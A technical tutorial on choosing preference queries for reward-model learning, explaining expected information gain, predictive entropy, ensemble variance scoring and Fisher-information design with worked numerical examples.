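# Choosing preference questions by expected information: infomax, Boltzmann and Thompson selection

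## Preference queries and the two kinds of uncertainty

In active preference learning, a machine learning system learns what people want by choosing pairs of options and asking which one they prefer. Each such question is called a query. The options might be two chatbot replies or two short clips of a moving robot. From the answers, the system estimates a reward function, which gives every option a numerical score, and then uses the scores to pick or train better behaviour.

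Infomax rules select the next query as the one whose answer is expected to reveal most about the unknown reward function. Boltzmann selection favours options that already score well, with some randomness. Thompson sampling draws plausible reward functions at random and compares the options that score best under them. Published tests conflict on which rule works best.

### Why comparisons, and what they cost

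People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a reason why training a chatbot on human-written example answers is not enough. They explain that no single text is the correct example of politeness or a good tone, and that comparing two drafts takes far less effort than writing an ideal one.

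Raters could instead score each item out of ten, but they would have to remember next week what a 7 meant today. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that someone rating a single item has nothing to compare it with, so consistency depends entirely on the rater. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human judgments and found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

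Their comparisons were quick and cheap to collect. The clips lasted one or two seconds and contractors took three to five seconds to answer, so 5,000 answers took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Comparing text takes longer. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, allow five minutes for a comparison of two summaries, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Hurrying raters may also make their answers less reliable. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that gathered 60,000 comparisons of summaries but produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers attributed this to labellers under time pressure, who had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

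Because of these costs, many experiments replace the person with a simulated rater, usually a large language model fitted to human preferences. Answers then cost almost nothing, but it is unclear whether people would have given the same ones.

### The query loop

Whatever the rule, the procedure around it looks much the same:

1. The system gathers a set of options, the candidate pool. For a chatbot these are different responses to one prompt.
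2. It chooses two of them.
3. A rater says which of the two is better.
4. The system refits its reward model, the function that scores options, to all the answers so far.
5. It returns to step 1 with a new prompt, and the refitted reward model can guide the next choice.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used a pool of 100 responses to each prompt, all from one small language model, and updated the reward model after every batch of 32 prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) took one response from each of 30 language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) drew 16 responses from the model being trained, so the pool changed as that model improved.

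A pool of 16 contains 120 possible pairs, a pool of 30 contains 435, and a pool of 100 contains 4,950. The rater sees only one pair, and the rest of the subject is about how to choose it in step 2.

The simplest method is to choose queries at random. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe the standard practice as sampling two distinct responses from the language model and sending them for feedback. This passive sampling, which can also mean drawing a random pair from the pool, is the baseline for comparing other rules. It makes no use of earlier answers, but a badly mistaken reward model cannot bias its choices. The alternative is an acquisition function, which scores each possible query so that the system can ask the one with the highest score.

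### From an answer to a belief

To learn from an answer, the system needs some assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers option $a$ to option $b$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

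If $a$ and $b$ have equal rewards, the rater picks $a$ with probability 0.5. If $a$ has reward 2 and $b$ has reward 1, the probability is 0.73, so the rater picks the worse option about one time in four. If the rewards are −1 and −6, a gap of 5, the probability is 0.993, and the rater picks the worse option about once in 150 queries. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

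Researchers use this model for convenience and adjust it. Under the model, a rater facing a reward gap of 5 chooses the better option with probability 0.993, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are chosen uniformly at random, which lowers the probability to 0.94. Raters also differ in reliability, and Liu and colleagues describe versions of the model that multiply the reward difference by a reliability number for each rater. A rater with reliability 0.2 answers as noisily at a gap of 5 as a rater with reliability 1 does at a gap of 1.

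Given such a model, the learner can hold a probability for each reward function that might be true and revise these probabilities after each answer. The revised distribution is the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward function $r$ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed answers if $r$ were true:

$$p(r \mid \text{answers}) \propto p(r) \prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid r)$$

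Suppose the learner knows that two responses have rewards 2 and 1 but has no idea which is which. After one answer in favour of the left-hand response, the probability that it is the better one rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second answer in its favour raises the probability to 0.88, while a second answer against it returns the probability to 0.5. When the reward model is a neural network, researchers can't calculate the posterior exactly, so they approximate it, often with an ensemble of reward models trained on the same answers.

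Entropy measures how much uncertainty a distribution holds. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with probability 0.9 about 0.47 bits, and a certainty 0. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits.

### Two ways to be at fifty-fifty

One query might compare the replies "Hello" and "Hi", which the user likes equally well. Another might compare a reply in Spanish with one in Portuguese, when the user reads only one of these languages and the learner does not yet know which. In both cases the learner gives each reply a 0.5 probability of being preferred, so the entropy of the answer is 1 bit.

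The greetings have equal rewards under every reward function that the learner considers possible, so even a learner that knew the user's tastes perfectly would predict each answer with probability 0.5. This uncertainty is choice noise, which the statistical literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. For the two languages, suppose the rewards differ by 10 but the learner doesn't know which is higher. A learner that knew the reward function would predict the answer almost perfectly, with less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty remaining. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance of the reward function, and an answer can remove it.

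*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the same contrast with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

Young (2026) gives the exact form of this split in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Choice noise is the average entropy that would remain in the predicted answer if the reward function were known. Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted answer minus this noise, and it equals the expected information gain, which infomax rules try to maximise.

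A rule that looks only for predictions near 0.5 does not distinguish the greetings from the languages. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, therefore conjectured that epistemic uncertainty is the better guide to a question's usefulness. Gleave and Irving found a result consistent with this. They trained a reward model on 4,096 human comparisons of summaries, chosen because the model's predictions for them were closest to 0.5, and it ended up no more accurate than with random selection. They attribute this to noise that varied greatly from pair to pair and obscured the epistemic uncertainty. They may be right, but their experiment does not establish it, because rules based on ensemble disagreement, which are meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, did no better.

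Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but Young shows that this depends on which data. This dependence is perhaps the strongest argument for choosing queries carefully. In his example, there is a hidden fair bit and two sources to ask about it. The first source answers with a fresh coin toss each time, unrelated to the bit, and the second answers with the bit itself. A million answers from the first source leave the full bit of uncertainty, while one answer from the second removes it. Likewise, no number of comparisons between greetings will reveal which language the user reads.

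The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is no longer random to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, if half the raters like short replies and half like long ones, a learner with a single reward function for all raters has to treat their disagreement as choice noise, while a learner that tracks who is answering could learn which raters prefer which.

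When asked the same query twice, the simulated rater of Dwaracherla and colleagues gives the same answer only about 62% of the time. A Bradley-Terry rater would be this consistent if every pair differed in reward by about 1. They believe, but did not measure, that most of this noise comes from differences among raters, because one person would seldom contradict herself on the same question. Either way, their learner could not tell raters apart.

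### Five responses to one prompt

A small example lets us compare the rules by hand. Suppose a language model has produced five responses, A to E, to one prompt. The learner knows that A and B have rewards 2 and 1, and that C and D have rewards −1 and −6, but not which response in each pair has the higher reward. E's reward is either +4 or −4. These three unknowns are independent, and each has two equally likely outcomes, so there are eight equally likely reward functions, or 3 bits of uncertainty.

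| Reward function | A | B | C | D | E | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −6 | +4 | E |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −6 | −4 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −6 | −1 | +4 | E |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −6 | −1 | −4 | A |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −6 | +4 | E |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −6 | −4 | B |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | −6 | −1 | +4 | E |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | −6 | −1 | −4 | B |

The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, and there are ten possible pairs. The predicted probability that the rater prefers A to B is exactly 0.5, and it is the same for C over D. It is 0.54 for A over E, averaged over the eight rows, and 0.96 for A over D. If you could show the rater only one pair, which would you choose?

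### What the answer is for

This arguably depends on how the answer is used. Queries in this literature serve three purposes, and authors do not always say which one they intend.

The goal may be to learn the reward function itself, so that the learner can predict preferences between any two options, including bad ones. Gleave and Irving evaluated their reward models this way, by accuracy on comparisons held out from training. For this purpose, the order of C and D is as worth learning as anything else in the table.

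Or the learner may only want to find the best response. No row of the table has C or D as the best response, so a learner with this aim does not need to know their order. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the finished reward model to choose the highest-scoring of 100 responses and recorded how often the simulated rater preferred it to an ordinary response from the same language model. A reward model that does well on one purpose may not do well on the other. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore includes a separate test of how well its trained reward models choose among eight responses to a new prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues warn of a related mismatch between fitting a reward function to comparisons and then using it to train an agent, which may make the agent behave worse.

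Finally, the answers may be used to train another model. Melikidze and colleagues collect pairs to publish as a dataset, and they judge a selection rule by how well other models perform after training on the pairs it picked. They use the reward model inside their loop to choose pairs. A pair's value then depends on what the other model can learn from a better and a worse response side by side, so A against D might be a good choice even though the learner can already predict the answer with high confidence.

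## Expected information gain, defined and computed

Expected information gain measures how much the answer to a query would reduce uncertainty about the reward function, averaged over the answers the rater might give. It suits a learner whose aim is to learn the reward function itself. Infomax rules maximise this quantity or a proxy that is easier to compute.

### Two formulas for one quantity

Write $r$ for the unknown reward function and $y$ for the rater's answer to a query about options $a$ and $b$. Before the query, the learner's uncertainty about $r$ is the entropy of its posterior, $H(r)$. After the answer, an entropy of $H(r \mid y)$ remains. The learner can't know the answer in advance, so it averages over both answers, weighting each by its predicted probability:

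$$\text{EIG}(a, b) = H(r) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(r \mid y)\big]$$

All of these entropies are conditional on the earlier answers. This expected drop in entropy is called the mutual information between $r$ and $y$.

In the five-response example, the learner starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. If it asks the rater to compare E with A, the probability that the rater prefers E is 0.46 under the learner's current beliefs. That answer would make the learner almost sure that E's reward is +4 and would leave 2.04 bits of uncertainty. An answer in favour of A would leave 2.38 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 2.23 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.77 bits.

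A single answer can also leave the learner less certain than before. Suppose the rater has already preferred C to D, which leaves only 0.06 bits of uncertainty about their order. If the learner asks again and the rater picks D, the two answers cancel and the uncertainty returns to 1 bit. However, uncertainty never rises when averaged over the possible answers.

To get the other formula, consider the total uncertainty about $r$ and $y$ together. We can count it by starting with the reward function and adding whatever uncertainty about the answer remains, or by starting with the answer and adding whatever uncertainty about the reward function remains. The totals must be equal:

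$$H(r) + \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(y \mid r)\big] = H(y) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(r \mid y)\big]$$

Moving one term across each way gives

$$H(r) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(r \mid y)\big] = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(y \mid r)\big]$$

The left side is the definition above. The right side contains only entropies of the answer. Let $p_r$ be the probability that the rater prefers $a$ if $r$ is the true reward function, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of $p_r$ over the posterior. Then

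$$\text{EIG}(a, b) = h(\bar{p}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[h(p_r)\big], \qquad h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

In words, this is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The subtracted term is the choice noise. A query therefore scores well when each plausible reward function gives a confident prediction of the rater's choice, but those predictions differ.

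A comparison has two possible answers, so the entropy of the answer is at most 1 bit, and choice noise can only lower the expected information gain below that. The gain reaches 1 bit only if the reward functions split evenly between the two answers and the rater makes no mistakes. The five-response example starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, so even a perfect rater would need at least three queries on average to settle it. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, considers the 1-bit limit an important drawback of comparisons in robotics. A comparison gives the robot only the person's choice between two options, whereas a demonstration shows it an action at every time step.

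### Where the measure came from

Expected information gain is older than machine learning with human preferences. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) used Shannon's entropy, developed for communication, to measure how much an experiment reveals about unknown parameters, given a prior distribution over them. He applied this measure to the design of experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

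MacKay (1992) applied the approach to learning systems that choose their own training data, in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. He pointed out that the design then doesn't depend on the tests someone will later apply to the data, or on the losses attached to any decision. This is convenient when nobody knows yet what the reward model will be for, but when the use is known, the score doesn't reflect it.

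MacKay derived three criteria from three choices of what to gain information about. All of them assume that the true answer is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and he thought this might be their main weakness. In the example, C against D is worth 0.94 bits if the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the rater instead answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same query is worth 0.69 bits, so a learner that leaves out these random answers will overestimate what it learns.

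In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues made the measure practical for complicated models and applied it to preferences. Earlier work, including MacKay's, had mostly calculated the entropy of the posterior directly. Houlsby and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard. First, a reward model may have many parameters, and estimating the entropy of a distribution over them from samples tends to introduce bias. Second, the calculation needs a trial update of the posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query, which means 9,900 updates per prompt for a pool of 100 responses.

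The formula based on the answer's entropy avoids both problems. The answer to a comparison has only two values, however many parameters the reward model has, so its entropy takes one line to calculate. The learner also needs only its current posterior, because the formula doesn't depend on how it would update. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, and many later papers use that name for expected information gain.

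### Estimating the score from samples

A learner with a neural reward model can't average over every possible reward function, but it can average over a sample of them:

1. Draw $K$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_K$ from the posterior.
2. Calculate the reward of every option in the candidate pool under each of them.
3. For each pair, turn the reward differences into $K$ predicted probabilities, $p_k = 1/(1 + e^{-(r_k(a) - r_k(b))})$.
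4. Average these to get $\bar{p}$, and calculate its entropy $h(\bar{p})$.
5. Calculate the entropy of each $p_k$ separately, and average those entropies.
6. Subtract the result of step 5 from that of step 4, and show the rater the pair with the largest difference.

The estimate is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{EIG}}(a, b) = h\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k)$$

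With 100 responses and ten sampled reward functions, step 2 takes 1,000 reward calculations, and the rest is simple arithmetic on the 4,950 pairs. Programs that use natural logarithms give the score in nats instead of bits (1 bit is about 0.69 nats), which doesn't change the ranking.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, estimated both terms this way for simulated control tasks. They tried drawing samples from an ensemble of reward networks with different random initial weights, and from a single network with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass so that repeated passes give different rewards. Neither method gives true samples from the posterior, so the scores remain approximate even when $K$ is large.

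A small $K$ introduces another error, making the score too low on average. With one sample, the two terms are identical, so every pair scores zero. With two samples, C against D scores 0.94 bits if the samples disagree about the order and zero if they agree. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.47 bits, half the true value. With ten independent samples, the chance that all agree about C and D is only 1 in 512.

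### Scores for the five responses

The example has eight equally likely reward functions, so we can use all of them as the samples and get exact scores. For C against D, the rater picks C with probability 0.993 under half the reward functions and 0.007 under the other half. These predictions average 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction on its own has an entropy of 0.06 bits, so the score is 0.94. For A against B, the predictions are 0.73 and 0.27. These also average 0.5, but each has an entropy of 0.84 bits, so the score is 0.16.

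| Query | Average prediction for the first option | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the predictions | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C against D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| E against A or B | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| E against C or D | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| A against B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| A or B against C or D | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

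(Separate rounding explains why the second and third rows are each out by 0.01.)

Infomax therefore picks C against D, although neither can be the best response. This choice is right by infomax's own measure, because the order of C and D is one of the 3 bits the learner doesn't know, and their rewards are so far apart that the rater will almost certainly order them correctly. The order of A and B is also one bit, but the rater picks the worse of them about one time in four, so one answer reveals little. A team including Gal, Foster and Rainforth objects that scores of this kind tend to favour data of limited relevance.

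The scores change after each answer. Once the rater has preferred C to D, repeating the query would yield only 0.04 bits. The top query becomes E against C, at 0.83 bits, because the learner now knows C's reward almost exactly and can use it as a reference point for E. So the second query infomax picks also includes a response that cannot be the best.

### When the rater is indifferent

A simpler rule, predictive entropy, leaves out the choice noise and picks the pair whose average prediction has the highest entropy. Houlsby and colleagues call it maximum entropy sampling. For a two-way answer, entropy peaks at a probability of 0.5 and falls equally on both sides, so the rule always picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 0.5. In the example, C against D ties with A against B because both have a predictive entropy of exactly 1 bit, even though one query has nearly six times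 the expected information gain of the other.

Suppose the language model also produces a sixth response, F, which is A with one comma moved, and the learner knows that the rater doesn't care about commas. A and F then have equal rewards under every reward function, so the expected information gain from comparing them is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

Suppose the rater has answered one query about A and B and one about C and D. Those two predictions have moved away from 0.5, so A against F is the only remaining pair with a full bit of predictive entropy. A learner that selects by predictive entropy will show this pair next. Because the answer is random and changes no beliefs, the learner will keep asking about the comma forever, even though E against whichever of C and D the rater preferred would yield an expected 0.83 bits of information.

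Some learners keep only one estimated reward for each option and pick the pair with the smallest gap between estimates. They get stuck on A against F in the same way, since its gap is zero. They also undervalue questions about E. If the estimates are average rewards, A has 1.5 and E has 0, which implies that the rater would pick A with probability 0.82. Averaging the probability itself over the eight reward functions gives 0.54, because E's reward is either far above A's or far below it.

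Comparing an option with itself is the extreme case of indifference. Every reward function gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the score is zero, the lowest possible. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh et al., 2020) proves this for its own score because volume removal, an earlier criterion, can select such a query.

Houlsby and colleagues explain that statisticians proposed predictive entropy for problems in which every measurement is equally noisy. The choice noise is then the same for every query, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. With comparisons, the noise depends on the reward gap, so the rankings can differ a great deal.

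Their experiments show both cases. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, predictive entropy and query by committee both did poorly. Query by committee picks the query on which the votes of sampled models are most evenly split. A vote records which option a model favours but not how confidently, so this method can't distinguish A against B from C against D either. On many of the real datasets, predictive entropy did as well as expected information gain, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Across all the classification datasets, expected information gain needed the fewest labelled examples on average. People's judgments of chatbot replies are probably closer to the noisy case, if the simulated rater of Dwaracherla and colleagues, which repeats its own answer only 62% of the time, is representative.

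Expected information gain is the better-founded score, but it doesn't always perform better in practice. Shin and colleagues compared it with a split vote among ensemble members, and their evidence favoured the vote.

### Gaussian process reward models

The formula also works for models without a fixed set of parameters, such as a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the rewards of any group of options follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel, which measures how similar two options are, determines how strongly their rewards are correlated. Such a model has infinitely many unknowns, so the entropy of its posterior is poorly defined, but the entropy of a two-way answer is still well defined.

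For a query about $a$ and $b$, the learner needs only the difference between their rewards. Its mean is $\mu = \mu_a - \mu_b$ and its variance is

$$v = \text{Var}(r(a)) + \text{Var}(r(b)) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r(a), r(b))$$

This literature usually replaces the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model with $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, which has a very similar shape and makes the averages easier to calculate. If we scale rewards so that the choice noise has a variance of 1, the score that Houlsby and colleagues derived is

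$$\text{EIG}(a, b) \approx h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{v + 1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{v + C^2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(v + C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04$$

As before, the first term is the entropy of the average prediction and the second is the average entropy of the predictions. The learner doesn't have to draw any samples.

For pairs that look like close calls, with $\mu = 0$, the score depends on how well the reward difference has been estimated. It is 0.04 bits when the estimate is good ($v = 0.1$) and 0.54 bits when it is poor ($v = 4$). A pair with $\mu = 2$ and $v = 4$ is not a close call, but it still scores 0.38 bits, far more than the well-estimated close call.

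The covariance lowers the score for pairs of near-identical responses. If the kernel treats two responses as almost identical, their rewards rise and fall together, so $v$ is close to zero, and the score is also close to zero when $\mu$ is zero. For an option compared with itself, $\mu$ and $v$ are both exactly zero, and the formula gives $1 - C/C = 0$.

Bıyık and colleagues give a similar formula for robot behaviour, with an adjustable noise level $\sigma$. Their printed formula seems to contain a slip, because its second term uses half the noise variance implied by their model of the rater. With $\sigma = 1$, if the learner already knows both rewards in a pair exactly and they differ by 1, the pair would score 0.16 bits. The correct score is zero, because the learner has nothing left to learn, and the formula from Houlsby and colleagues gives approximately that.

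Once comparisons come in, the posterior is no longer exactly normal, so the learner has to approximate it. This can lose more information than approximating the entropy does. Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information they lost by picking the top query under an approximate score. On one medical dataset, their shortcut for the average entropy lost 0.16%. Approximating the posterior with expectation propagation, which is slow but fairly accurate, raised the loss to about 7%, and the faster Laplace approximation raised it to about 40%. Bıyık and colleagues used the Laplace approximation for speed. They may have lost less because their problem was different, but they don't report a similar check.

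In a test with people, ten volunteers taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets, after privately assigning each target a score. The robot could vary the speed and angle of its shot, and each method learned from 15 comparisons. With a Gaussian process and infomax queries, the learned reward model predicted 74% of each volunteer's answers to five further random queries, against 62% when the 15 training queries were random. Volunteers rated the final shot 6.9 out of 9 with infomax queries and 5.1 with random ones. The differences were statistically significant, though the study had few participants and few test queries.

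The robot also used infomax queries with a simpler reward model, a weighted sum of speed and angle. Under this model, the best shot is always at an extreme, such as the fastest or the one furthest to the left, and never in the middle. The model predicted 62% of the answers, no better than the Gaussian process with random queries, and its final shots got a rating of only 3.4. MacKay suspected this weakness. Infomax picked the queries that were most informative under a model that couldn't represent what many of the volunteers wanted.

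## Scoring pairs with an ensemble of reward models

A learner with an ensemble of reward models can treat each member as a sample from the posterior and estimate expected information gain with the steps above. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues, both at Google DeepMind, used a simpler score for language models, the variance of the predicted preference probability across the ensemble. They sent the rater the pair with the highest variance. This rule tends to favour the same pairs as expected information gain, but it gives less weight to pairs with a clear favourite. Both scores work only if the ensemble's disagreement reflects what the learner doesn't know, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

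### How the variance rule picks a pair

For each prompt, the learner samples $N$ responses from the language model, scores them with every ensemble member, and turns the scores into preference probabilities $p_k$ for each pair, as it would to estimate expected information gain. It then calculates the variance of these probabilities across the ensemble and shows the rater the pair with the highest variance.

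With $M$ samples and an average prediction of $\bar{p}$, the score is

$$\text{score}(a, b) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k=1}^{M} (p_k - \bar{p})^2$$

Dwaracherla and colleagues used an ensemble of ten small neural networks. Each takes as input an embedding, the list of numbers that the language model uses internally to represent a prompt and response. The language model computes the embedding once per response, so scoring with ten networks takes little more computation than scoring with one. For each prompt, they drew 30 members at random from the ten, with replacement, so some members counted more than once and each had a 4% chance of being left out. Asghari and colleagues used 100 members and calculated the variance across all of them. Their ensemble added less than 5% to the size of a model with nine billion parameters.

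The 2024 listing of the rule seems to contain an error. It gives the preference probability as $R/(R+R')$, where $R$ and $R'$ are the two rewards, but the loss function in the same paper implies $e^R/(e^R+e^{R'})$, a form of the Bradley-Terry formula. The printed version fails when rewards are negative. If C has reward −1 and D has reward −6, it gives C, the better response, a probability of only 0.14. If E has reward −4 and A has reward 2, it gives E a value of 2, which is impossible for a probability. The experiments probably used exponentials, as the 2026 paper does, though the 2024 paper doesn't confirm this.

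Asghari and colleagues give an example of the pairs their score ranks highest and lowest, using a prompt to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. Out of 16 responses, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater who chooses between "positive" and "Neutral." shows the learner which label they think is right.

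However, this ensemble had not yet learned from any answers, so its members differed only in their random starting weights. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so even a random network will usually give them similar scores. The example suggests that the rule avoids near-duplicates from the start, but it doesn't show whether the rule finds the right questions once training begins.

For the five responses, we can again use all eight reward functions as the ensemble and calculate exact variances:

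| Query | Variance of the predictions | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| C against D | 0.243 | 0.94 |
| E against A or B | 0.209 | 0.77 |
| E against C or D | 0.158 | 0.63 |
| A against B | 0.053 | 0.16 |
| A or B against C or D | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Both scores rank the pairs in the same order, so the variance rule also begins with C against D. Dwaracherla and colleagues note that the rule can waste queries refining the reward estimate for a response that earlier answers have shown to be poor.

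### Why variance approximates information gain

Let $m$ be the average prediction for a pair. Near $m$, the entropy curve looks like a parabola. With natural logarithms,

$$h(p) \approx h(m) + h'(m)(p - m) - \frac{(p-m)^2}{2m(1-m)}$$

Now average both sides over the ensemble. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from an average cancel out, and the squared deviations become the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(p)] \approx h(m) - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{2m(1-m)}$$

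Expected information gain is $h(m) - \mathbb{E}[h(p)]$, so

$$\text{EIG} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{2m(1-m)} \text{ nats}$$

For A against B this gives 0.15 bits, close to the exact 0.16. For C against D it gives 0.70 bits instead of 0.94, because the predictions there are near 0 and 1, where the parabola fits badly. By standard inequalities, the true gain in nats is at most twice the approximation and at least $2\,\text{Var}(p)$, so a pair with a high variance is always fairly informative.

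A pair with a low variance can also be informative if its average prediction $m$ is far from 0.5. The variance rule leaves out the division by $2m(1-m)$, so the two scores can rank pairs differently. The division doubles the variance when $m$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by more than ten when $m$ is 0.05.

Suppose half the ensemble gives a limerick a 0.6 probability of being preferred to a haiku, and the other half gives it 0.4. For another prompt, half the ensemble gives a rude reply a 0.095 probability of being preferred to a polite one, and the other half gives it 0.005.

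| Query | Variance | Expected information gain (nats) | The same, if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick against haiku | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Rude reply against polite reply | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

The variance rule scores the limerick query much higher, while expected information gain ranks the rude reply higher. An answer in favour of the limerick would raise the probability that the 0.6 camp is right from 0.5 to 0.6. An answer in favour of the rude reply would raise the probability that the 0.095 camp is right from 0.5 to 0.95. The learner would get that answer only one time in 20, but it would learn enough from it to make the query more informative on average.

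If the rater clicks at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, a vote for the rude reply is quite likely to be a mistake. The last column allows for these random clicks, and there the limerick query scores best. The variance rule neglects pairs with a clear favourite, which is a fault if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly but gives some protection if they don't.

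### Interval widths and Fisher information

Researchers also describe a reward model's uncertainty with an interval around each reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, takes the ensemble's average reward $r$ and its standard deviation $u$, and sets the bounds at $r \pm \beta u$, where $\beta$ is a chosen scale. It gets an upper bound on the probability that the rater prefers $a$ by combining the top of $a$'s interval with the bottom of $b$'s, and a lower bound by doing the reverse:

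$$\overline{p} = \sigma\big(\overline{r}(a) - \underline{r}(b)\big), \qquad \underline{p} = \sigma\big(\underline{r}(a) - \overline{r}(b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and bars above and below mark the upper and lower bounds. The width $\overline{p} - \underline{p}$ is another way to score a query. Both the width and the variance rule measure the spread of the predicted probability, but the width ignores any correlation between the two rewards.

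This matters most for near-duplicates. With $\beta = 1$, C against D has a width of 0.987. If we add a copy of E with one comma moved, both versions have an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, so their width is 0.999, the highest of any pair. But we would learn nothing from the rater's answer, as with A and its copy F. The variance rule gives this pair a score of zero because it compares the two responses within each ensemble member before measuring the spread across members.

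The same step also protects the variance rule from differences in the members' overall reward levels. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so each member may learn a different overall level. These offsets cancel in a comparison but inflate the standard deviation of each reward across the ensemble. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps rewards close to zero, and warns that researchers often overlook this.

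The variance rule also has a close relative in the older statistics of experimental design. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, $r = \theta^\top z$, and the learner is trying to estimate the weights $\theta$. For a pair, let $d = z_a - z_b$ be the difference between the embeddings, and let $w = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability under the current best estimate. One answer then carries Fisher information $w\,dd^\top$ about the weights. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with the parameters. Adding it up over past answers, with a term $\lambda I$ for the prior, gives

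$$H = \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I$$

*RewardUQ* uses this matrix for one of its reward models, and approximates the posterior by a normal distribution with covariance $H^{-1}$. A larger determinant of $H$ means a smaller region of plausible weights. D-optimal design picks the query that increases the determinant most. One more answer changes it as follows:

$$\det(H + w\,dd^\top) = \det(H)\,(1 + wv), \qquad v = d^\top H^{-1} d$$

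The number $v$ is the variance of the reward difference between the two responses. The entropy of the normal distribution falls by $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + wv)$ nats, which is about $\frac{1}{2}wv$ when $v$ is small.

A small change in the reward difference changes the predicted probability by $w$ times as much, so $\text{Var}(p) \approx w^2 v$. Dividing this by $2m(1-m)$, which is about $2w$, gives $\frac{1}{2}wv$ again. D-optimal design and expected information gain therefore both rank pairs by $wv$ when the reward models disagree only slightly. The variance rule ranks them by $w^2v$. Since $w$ is largest for evenly matched pairs, this rule places pairs with a clear favourite further down the list.

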